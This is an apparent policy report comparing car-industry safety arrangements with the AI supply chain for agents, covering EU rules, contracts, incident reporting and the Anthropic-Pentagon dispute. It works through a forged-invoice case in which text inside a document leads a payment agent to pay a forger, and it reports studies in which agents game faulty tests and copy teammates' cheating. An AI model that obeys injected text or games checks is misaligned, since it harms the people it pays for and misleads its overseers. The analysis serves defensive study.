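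C has to do some testing too, because it knows which jobs it is filling and who applies. But a small user may not have enough data to detect a change. Suppose the agent rejects 60% of applicants with a career gap, and the update raises this to 70%. An employer with 20 such applicants a month would expect rejections to rise from 12 to 14, but chance alone often changes the count by two. Across 100 such employers, the total would rise from about 1,200 to 1,400, while chance would typically change it by only about 22. B could easily detect that increase, but only if its customers let it collect the results.

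### What the developer must tell the builder in Europe

The EU's AI Act gives builders some right to information. *Article 53*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Builders get separate documents. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), these must give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The developers' duties have applied to new models since August 2025, with an exception for many open-source models.

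artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information the builder must receive, which is mostly descriptive. It includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the technical means of integration and information about the training data, but not test results. So the AI Office can ask for A's bias tests, but to get them B has to argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without them.

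A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes this easier for builders. Developers that sign it to show how they comply with the Act promise to answer a builder's request for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A builder that thinks a developer has broken the rules can also complain to the Commission, which published its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* in July 2026. But B would first have to suspect that A was withholding something.

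Stronger duties apply to high-risk systems, including AI used in hiring, education and credit decisions. The Act requires the "provider" of such a system to show that it meets the requirements. B would be the provider if it sold its agent for use in hiring. If C, a retailer, instead bought a general office agent and decided to screen applicants with it, C would take on the provider's duties, possibly without intending to, because it had changed the system's purpose.

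The EU amended these rules in July 2026. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 25*, if someone else turns a company's system into a high-risk one, the company must tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and provide technical documentation and targeted access for testing. The company does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore avoid these duties by adding that ban to its terms, even if customers ignore it.

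The exception doesn't cover every supplier. Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its parts. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of parts, so A and B would need such an agreement. Developers of open-source general-purpose models need one too, although other open-source suppliers are exempt.

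*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. B might buy the model through a cloud company and use another firm's search tool, and would then need agreements with both.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the EU postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as B's. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties start in August 2028. Until the duties apply to B's system, B can ask A for a written agreement, but A can refuse.

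### Outside auditors

The US government is relying on voluntary promises. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work before they have standards to check against.

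An auditor with access to a developer's internal tests could find problems that no customer could. Whether this helps builders depends on who sees the report and what it covers. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 let customers request OpenAI's latest security audit once a year, which is a precedent for sharing, but a security audit examines how OpenAI protects data. To help B, an auditor would have to examine how the model behaves in ordinary work and how A tests new versions before release.

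### Who has to report an incident

Four sets of rules could apply when an agent fails. They differ in who must report the failure and how serious the harm must be before a report is required.

| Rules | Who reports | Main triggers | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, often the builder | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights law | 15 days, or less for the worst cases | Little effect until December 2027 |
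| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, most powerful models | The model developer | The same kinds of harm, if the model was involved; under the code, also serious security breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm; death or injury after a theft of the model or a loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
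| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar to California's, after amendments | 72 hours | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

The American laws are about extreme events. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The hiring agent could unfairly reject thousands of women, or another agent could pay a company's savings to a fraudster, without triggering a report in either state. Neither law requires a builder or user to report anything unless it also develops the models the law covers.

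The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closer to covering ordinary harm, since unlawful discrimination in hiring could violate fundamental rights. Under *Article 73*, B would have to report the incident once it had established that its agent caused it or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and in any case within 15 days. If C noticed the problem first, it would have to tell B and then the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns.

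The reporting rule doesn't require B to tell A. Their written agreement could, but the Act leaves the details of that agreement to A and B. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise to make it easier for builders and users to report incidents to them, but B can still choose not to. The developers' own contracts don't require such reports either. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require a customer to tell Anthropic promptly if someone has broken into its account, and to answer reasonable questions about whether it follows the usage policy, but not to report that its agent has harmed somebody.

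A might notice some failures without B's help, because it runs the model on its own servers and can monitor the requests. But it would see only the applications and the model's answers, each of which might look reasonable, and wouldn't know who got the job. If B had downloaded an open model and run it on its own computers, A would see nothing.

Developers of the most powerful models must themselves report serious incidents under the AI Act, but they can't report an incident that an agent builder keeps to itself. Another builder using the same model could then make the same mistake, and the authorities might not connect the two cases.

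Companies also have a reason to avoid careful monitoring. Reed and colleagues argue that it creates evidence that a company knew about a problem, while a company that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. The Commission has tried to reduce this fear for developers. Its reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A rejected applicant's lawyer can still ask for the same records.

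### What the developers' contracts promise

The standard contracts of three large developers give customers little protection if a model performs badly. Large customers may negotiate better terms, which they rarely publish.

Anthropic provides its services "as is" and doesn't promise that the model's answers are accurate. The customer has to judge whether the answers suit its purpose and when a human should review them. OpenAI went slightly further in its May 2025 agreement by promising that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation doesn't cover how the model treats career gaps, B can't complain that A broke such a promise.

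Both companies cap what they owe a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on the contract archive ConductAtlas, indicates that OpenAI's 2026 agreement kept both limits. The page's summary is machine-generated, so it is weaker evidence than the contract itself.

The developers do offer indemnities, but these mostly cover intellectual property claims, such as copyright. Google Cloud offers one for its models' output and training data. But Anthropic's indemnity doesn't apply if the claim arises from combining its services with technology it did not provide, and an agent usually combines a model with other companies' tools.

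In return, customers promise to cover a broader range of claims. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a builder had to cover claims against OpenAI related to the builder's application. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to the data they provide or to use that breaks its policies. Google extended its customers' promise in October 2026 to include breaches involving AI agents, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, again in a machine-generated summary. In the Anthropic and OpenAI contracts, the cap on liability doesn't apply to these promises to cover claims. A builder could therefore owe the developer far more than it paid in fees, while the developer's uncapped promise covers little besides intellectual property.

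The newest terms address agents directly. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make the customer responsible for agents' actions and the "content they share on your behalf". The customer must also set limits on the agent, supervise it as closely as the task requires and take responsibility for its purchases. This is reasonable for mistakes that a spending limit or a check by the customer would catch, but harder to defend when the cause is something only the developer could have known.

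A new version of the model can be such a cause. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required notice of an update only if the update materially reduced what the services could do. A version that is better at most tasks but judges career gaps more harshly would probably not require notice.

Customers can get better terms from suppliers if a regulator requires them to. British financial firms that outsource important work must ensure that the supplier tells them about developments that could affect the work, cooperates with the regulator and allows access to relevant data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial customers, but they expect AI developers to resist similar promises about agents because agents' actions are hard to predict.

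### Who pays for the hiring agent's mistake

Suppose rejected applicants sue C and win $3 million. C paid B $200,000 in the past year, and B's contract has the same kind of cap as the developers' contracts. B paid A $500,000 for the model.

| Company | Share of the $3 million | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C, the user | At least $2.8 million | It made the hiring decisions, and can recover little from B |
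| B, the builder | At most $200,000 | Its contract with C caps what it owes |
| A, the developer | Probably nothing | It promised no particular performance, and its indemnity covers only intellectual property |

C may not recover even the $200,000, because it would have to show that B broke a promise. If C succeeds, B could try to recover its loss from A. The $200,000 is well below the $500,000 cap in B's contract with A, but A owes nothing unless it broke a promise or a legal duty.

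As with the cyclist hit by a robotaxi, the caps don't limit what the applicants can claim. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against the company that supplied employers' screening software. If the applicants sued B in the same way, B could owe them the full $3 million. If they sued A, A might ask B to pay under a promise like the one in OpenAI's 2025 agreement. B, probably the smallest of the three companies, could then have to pay for a change that A made. The EU's new Product Liability Directive wouldn't help these applicants, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination.

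### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon

Developers also use contracts to restrict what customers do with a model. Anthropic's standard terms, for example, let it suspend a customer that breaks its usage policy. But a powerful customer may reject such limits, as the US Department of Defense did in its dispute with Anthropic.

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The military also used Anthropic's model, Claude, through software from the data company Palantir. In that arrangement, Anthropic was the developer, Palantir the builder and the military the user. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused to give way in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop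 using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not kept up with AI, which can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of someone's life. It also said its two limits were narrow and, as far as it knew, had not obstructed any mission.

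The government replied that the law already restricts both activities, and that elected leaders and commanders should decide how to use a lawful tool. It also argued that a supplier able to influence its model might change or withdraw it during an operation. Anthropic said it could not alter or switch off Claude once it was running on the military's classified networks.

One of the two limits depends partly on a technical question, how reliable Claude is in a weapon, and Anthropic probably knew more about that than the Pentagon did. The Pentagon knew more about the weapon and its other safeguards, so joint testing might have narrowed the disagreement. The other limit concerns whether the government should combine data on millions of citizens, a political choice that no test can settle. A company can refuse to sell its product for that purpose, but its refusal is a poor substitute for a law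 because the government can turn to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it.

The designation also affected defense contractors that used Claude in their military work. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found the designation under one law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

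On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. A developer that can cut off access or change its model can enforce its limits, which Mobileye could not do with Tesla, but the ruling lets a government customer cite that same control as a reason to exclude the developer. A builder in Palantir's position may have to replace the model in a finished product because of a dispute between its supplier and its customer.

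## Which car-industry arrangements could work for models inside agents, and which would not?

Written assumptions of use and a right to refuse changes could work well for AI agents, because a builder can enforce both in software. An interface agreement could work if developers offered the same one to all builders. Making one company answerable would help people who suffer losses, but only if that company could hold back a model update. Reporting modeled on car-crash reporting would miss most failures unless companies found a new way to notice harm. Having the developer run agents itself would suit a few common tasks.

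### A forged invoice

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model, a builder turns it into an agent that pays invoices, and a hotel chain uses the agent. The agent reads each emailed invoice, compares it with the chain's orders and pays up to $20,000 without human approval. It sends an employee anything that looks wrong.

A forger sends invoices that appear to come from the hotels' laundry company. The order numbers are real, but the bank account is the forger's, and a note on each invoice says that the finance office has already confirmed the new account. The old version of the model sent such invoices to an employee. The developer then releases a version that resolves more discrepancies without help and treats the note as confirmation. Over three weeks, the agent pays eight forged invoices of $15,000 each, a total of $120,000, before the laundry company asks why it hasn't been paid.

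The builder had tested the new version on 1,000 invoices before switching:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoices handled correctly, out of 950 | 911 | 940 |
| Forged invoices stopped, out of 50 | 49 | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 96% | 98% |

The builder looked only at the overall accuracy, which can also mislead in real updates. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse on individual cases, and that no single signal predicts which ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such losses in models that judge search results. Between two recent versions of Google's Gemini Flash, the rate of these losses was only 2.3% with one set of instructions, but another set produced much higher rates for nearly all the model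 families.

### Where agents differ from cars

A robotaxi does one job on roads its developer has chosen. The hotel chain could ask the same agent to dispute a bill or renew a contract, and each new task brings new ways to lose money. The builder can't test all of them unless it restricts what the agent can do.

Forgers can also look for a forgery that works and then use it against every copy of the agent. Low sun can blind a car's camera, but the glare doesn't change in response to the car's weaknesses. If attempts are independent and the agent misses 2% of forgeries, a forger who sends 50 different ones has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agent misses 20%, ten attempts give the forger an 89% chance. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) had a simulated caller try to defraud four banking agents in 107 tasks. The agents stayed secure in only 49% to 65% of them. In some tasks,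 the final request would have been harmless by itself, but the caller had already said something that made it suspicious. Each agent attempted each task once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The loss may go unnoticed for weeks because the forged invoice leads to an ordinary payment from the hotel chain's own account. Identity checks don't help when the authorized payer causes the loss (*Agentic Commerce Bench*, 2026). The invoices also contain prices and suppliers' bank details, so the hotel chain may not let the builder or the developer keep them. Waymo, by contrast, owns its cars and can collect their driving data.

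A change to a model reaches far more companies than a new brake pad does, because one model may run inside thousands of builders' products. Some changes come without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse, although the interface builders use had not changed. One affected up to 16% of requests.

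Agents are easier than cars in three respects. First, the builder can log everything the agent reads, writes and pays. But a log doesn't show why the agent made a payment, and Reed and colleagues warn that a model's own explanation may be plausible but untrue.

Testing an agent is also cheap. If it stopped 3,000 forgeries in a row, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it misses no more than one in 1,000. At an assumed 20 cents per run, the test would cost $600, while the same evidence for a truck's backup steering would require activating real parts 3,000 times. But the result applies only to the kinds of forgery in the test.

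Finally, the builder can return every customer to the old version within minutes, if the developer still offers it. *The CASE Framework* (2026) recommends trying a change on a small group first, and rolling back code, instructions and policies as one unit. Otherwise the old model might run with new instructions nobody has tested it with. Rolling back doesn't recover money already paid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes.

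### Does safety carry over from the parts to the whole?

A safe model doesn't guarantee a safe agent, and two agents that are each safe can be dangerous together. Suppose one of the hotel chain's agents can update suppliers' bank details but can't make payments, and another can pay only accounts on file. Neither agent can send money to a forger by itself, but together they can if the first replaces a supplier's account with the forger's and the second pays it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that such failures are possible when a harmful result requires a combination of abilities, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

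Accountants have long given these two tasks to different employees for the same reason. Separating the tasks helps less if both agents run on the same model and misread the same forged note. A monitor that reads everything both agents read could catch the problem, but *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) notes that agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms.

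*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common these combinations are among skills, the add-ons that give agents new abilities. An automated scanner flagged pairs of skills that might be dangerous together, and people judged a sample with help from language models. About 18% of the flagged pairs were real risks, which implies that one registry contains roughly 14,000 risky pairs that checking each skill separately would miss.

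The software around the model also affects safety. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with four harnesses, which give a model its instructions, tools and permissions. Each of the 20 combinations ran on 328 office tasks that contained a planted attack, for example in a file or on a web page. The agents did something unsafe in 68% of the 6,560 runs. Because every task contained an attack, this is not the failure rate for ordinary work. The OpenClaw harness resisted the attacks best with three of the models, and Hermes did best with the other two, so a builder can't identify the safest harness without testing it with the model they plan to use.

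An agent that behaves well alone may also behave differently in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test and told agents to report an impossible task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test. The results below come from separate experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

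| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| The work of six neighbors in a network of 256 agents, at least one of which had cheated | 44% |
| The work of six neighbors in such a network, none of which had cheated | 2% |

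Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on a second problem, either. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread among agents that pay invoices. At the hotel chain, the equivalent would be one agent marking the forger's account as approved on a shared supplier list. If other agents then accepted similar forgeries, testing agents individually would not reveal it.

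### Operating conditions and safety cases for agents

One way to deal with interacting parts is to test the whole agent within set operating conditions. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed adapting the car industry's operating conditions to AI in general. Khlaaf argued that without them, evaluating a general-purpose model's safety was "intractable" because the model had too many possible uses.

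The invoice agent's conditions could be narrow. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes an "operational envelope" that sets out an agent's permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, legal limits and degree of independence. The builder could let the agent pay known accounts, forbid it to change bank details and require an employee's approval for payments above $20,000. A certificate would then cover only the version of the agent that passed the tests.

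Tuan and Sanyal's pilot generated 1,800 test scenarios for four regulated industries. Their method covered 48% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33% for a method based on invented users. Its advantage over simpler ways of asking a model to write tests was not statistically reliable.

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts the car industry's operating conditions to agents that defend computer networks. A company declares which machines an agent may act on, at what times, with what data and how drastically. For example, the agent may isolate a test computer but not revoke credentials across the whole organization. In one scenario, an agent mistakes an approved data migration for an attack and cuts off a server, because the declared conditions didn't include the migration. Under the framework, the user must set the conditions, and the vendor must validate them and disclose known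 limits. Kang and colleagues applied the framework to two hypothetical failures, not to a working security center.

Safety cases are harder to adapt because they apply to a particular version of a system. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, provide templates but note that an owner can't freeze a system whose model somebody else updates. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that changes may come too fast for people to update the safety case by hand. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), official guidance is fairly clear about the kinds of evidence expected, but nobody has specified which records of an open-ended agent's actions would be enough.

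A safety case can also leave unclear which parts of a system it covers. External reviewers examined Google DeepMind's safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. They could not tell whether the "model" in the argument included tools, memory and safeguards. A builder that relied on this argument would not know whether adding a payment tool had invalidated it.

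Another approach is to divide the argument among the parts. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose that each of three layers guarantee something with a stated probability, provided the layer before it has kept its own guarantee. If the guarantees fail with probabilities *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, then

*P*(all three hold) ≥ 1 − (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃)

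This is true even if the failures are related. If each layer fails for 1% of payments, at least 97% of payments are safe. A hotel chain making 10,000 payments a year could still make 300 unsafe ones. A model update can also change one of the probabilities without anyone measuring it again. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating these probabilities and determining the effect of later changes as open problems.

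### Six arrangements tested on the forged invoice

| Arrangement | What it depended on for cars | Does this hold for agents? | Effect on the $120,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assumptions of use | Conditions that someone could measure and enforce | Yes, for specific actions such as payments | Prevented, if the payment tool enforces them |
| Interface agreement | A few partners who could negotiate | No, but standard terms could replace negotiation | Prevented, if the builder tests for this kind of forgery |
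| One answerable company | Control over the whole product | Only partly | Not prevented, but easier to recover |
| Reporting by every company | A crash that somebody noticed | Rarely | Not prevented, but others get a warning |
| Veto for another company | Something the other side needed | Not needed while the old version is available | Prevented, if the builder detects the change |
| Supplier runs the service | One company that sees and can change everything | For a few common tasks | Perhaps smaller, because of a quick rollback |

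### Written assumptions of use

A developer can state assumptions for a few dangerous actions, even though it can't list every condition under which its model is safe. For payments, it could say that text inside a document must never authorize a transfer, and that something other than the model must check each new bank account.

The builder can write that check in ordinary code. If the payment tool refuses every account that an employee hasn't approved, the forged note fails however the model interprets it. Tesla's Autopilot software enforced its seat belt requirement in a similar way. If the assumption appears only in the developer's documentation, it offers no more protection than Autopilot's manual did.

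The builder may still leave out the check because its customers dislike interruptions, much as Tesla had a commercial reason not to restrict Autopilot. So developers would need to publish their assumptions for each model version, and somebody would have to write standard tests of whether each safeguard can be bypassed. The hotel chain or its insurer could run those tests before relying on the agent.

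### An interface agreement for thousands of builders

A carmaker and its supplier can spend months negotiating who does what. A developer with 5,000 builders can't, but it could offer them all the same terms:

- Each version has its own name, which the developer never reuses for a different version.
- The old version stays available for at least 30 days after a new one appears.
- The release notes describe changes in behavior, such as a greater tendency to act without asking.
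- Builders can report faults to a named contact, who has to answer by a deadline.

Chishti and colleagues describe how the builder would use that time to write down its requirements, test each kind of risk separately and block any update that fails. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) shows what such a test might look like. It has an agent screen 60 invoices and separately scores how many of the bad ones the agent catches, because missing one is the costly mistake.

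With 60 forged invoices, the builder would expect the old version to miss about one and the new version about 12. If the builder blocks any update that misses five or more, it would wrongly block a version as good as the old one less than 1% of the time, and let through one as bad as the new one less than 1% of the time. But this works only if the test includes forged notes about changed accounts, and Chishti and colleagues say there is still no systematic way to ensure that such tests cover the behavior that matters.

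Builders could also pool their tests, and the developer would have to run them before each release. If 5,000 builders each contributed 100 tests, a full run at 20 cents per test would cost $100,000. An independent body should keep the tests, because a good score would prove little if the developer had trained its model on them.

### One answerable company

The builder is the natural choice to be legally responsible for the invoice agent, because it chose the model, wrote the instructions and connected the payment tool. If the law made it responsible, the hotel chain would not have to find out whether the model, the instructions or the tool caused the loss. The builder would also have a reason to test updates before its customers got them.

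But the builder may be a start-up with little money and no way to examine the model. Britain checks the funds and ability of the company answerable for a self-driving car. Similar checks would make sense for agents that move large sums or make important decisions about people, but would be excessive for an agent that sorts photographs. The builder would also need insurance and the right to refuse the developer's updates.

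Some laws hold the company that uses an agent responsible for the agent's mistakes. Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank's trial of an agent that checked new customers against a sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because one rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. The law would have held the bank, not the vendor, liable for these mistakes. Liability gives a company a good reason to test an agent, but a hotel chain is less likely than a bank to employ people who know how.

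### Reports from every company

Ford failed to report crashes that it didn't know about, and companies would often be unaware of agents' failures too. The builder's log would list eight successful payments, and the developer would see only requests about ordinary-looking invoices. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, 97% of the unsafe runs still completed the task. A reporting duty would therefore need other triggers, such as a disputed payment or one the bank reverses.

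The companies could avoid duplicate reports by using one incident number for each disputed payment. The hotel chain would file the first report, and the builder and the developer would add what they know under the same number. The public part could list the amount, the agent and model versions, the tool and the type of failure. The invoice would stay with the hotel chain unless an investigator needed it. This would protect suppliers' details, but other builders might not learn how the forged note was worded.

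Recording the model version lets the developer warn others who use it. Sheh and Geappen compare this with food, where batch numbers let a manufacturer trace contamination to an ingredient, and the supplier can then alert everyone else who bought that batch. Each company might dismiss its own case as an isolated fraud, but a shared database could reveal the pattern, as it could for carmakers that share a software supplier.

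A regulator would have to limit the reporting duty to some agents, because it could hardly supervise thousands of builders as closely as NHTSA supervises the 106 companies named in its crash-reporting order. It could start with agents that can make payments above a certain amount.

### The right to block an update

PACCAR could put a person back in Aurora's trucks because Aurora wanted to keep working with it. A small agent builder has no such influence over a large model developer, but it may be able to keep using the old version of a model. Vaid, for example, fixed the exact versions of OpenAI's models through the company's programming interface. But Chishti and colleagues found that developers rarely identify versions precisely, and a builder can refuse a new version only until the developer retires the old one.

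*Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further and proposes suspending an agent whenever its model changes, until the agent passes new tests. It would allow no exceptions for the two most critical groups of agents. The hotel chain could pay its invoices by hand for a few days once, but not every two weeks. Keeping the old version running during the tests would be better, unless that version has a security flaw.

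The hotel chain needs its own veto. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates that cap how independently an agent may act. The chain could use such a cap to require approval for every payment until it trusts the new version, without switching the agent off.

A veto is probably most useful early. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent warned other agents about a cheat. After the warning, 20% of them cheated when the cheat was unlabeled, and 82% did when the record already marked it as accepted. Blocking the update before any forged account is on the supplier list may therefore work better than warning the other agents later.

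### A developer that runs the agent itself

If the developer sold the invoice agent directly, it could compare disputed payments with changes in the model and return every customer to the old version at once. Waymo has a similar advantage with its cars. Selling directly could work for tasks that many companies share, such as paying invoices, but the developer can't learn every trade its builders serve. Competing with those builders might also discourage them from reporting problems. Mobileye runs the same risk with its customers.

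The developer would also judge its own repairs, as Waymo did before its cars returned to the freeway and repeated their mistakes. Outside review could help, but it is slow. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's safety case. A developer that released a new version every month would replace the model before such a review ended. Reviewers could instead examine how the developer tests and releases its models, and check a few updates in detail.

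### Who should fix the model, and do cars mislead?

Some researchers argue that safety is a property of the deployed system, not the model. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) propose that auditors trace how components affect one another along the supply chain, in addition to model testing. The invoice case supports their proposal, since the hotel chain would have lost nothing if the same model had only summarized invoices.

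The model still matters. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the model Qwen3.7-Plus resisted attacks best in all four harnesses. A builder can block payments to unapproved accounts, but if only the developer controls the model, the builder can't retrain it to stop treating a note in a document as permission. If the developer doesn't fix this, thousands of builders have to find the same fault and work around it. A sensible division would make the developer responsible for faults that appear across many products, and the builder responsible for how the model works with the builder's own instructions and tools.

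Reed and colleagues doubt that self-driving cars offer many general lessons, because the rules for them focus on testing and certifying one specific activity before use. Kang and colleagues use the comparison but consider it limited, because harm from cyber-defense agents can spread across many customers and providers, the agents' software supply chain is longer, and attackers may target the logs and safeguards.

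These are good reasons not to copy mileage statistics or a fixed driving test, but weaker reasons not to copy how companies share information. A builder that doesn't know the model has changed is in much the same position as a software supplier that doesn't know about a new brake pad. The comparison works best for agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools. If an agent chooses other companies' tools and agents while it works, the builder can't know beforehand which companies it needs an agreement with.
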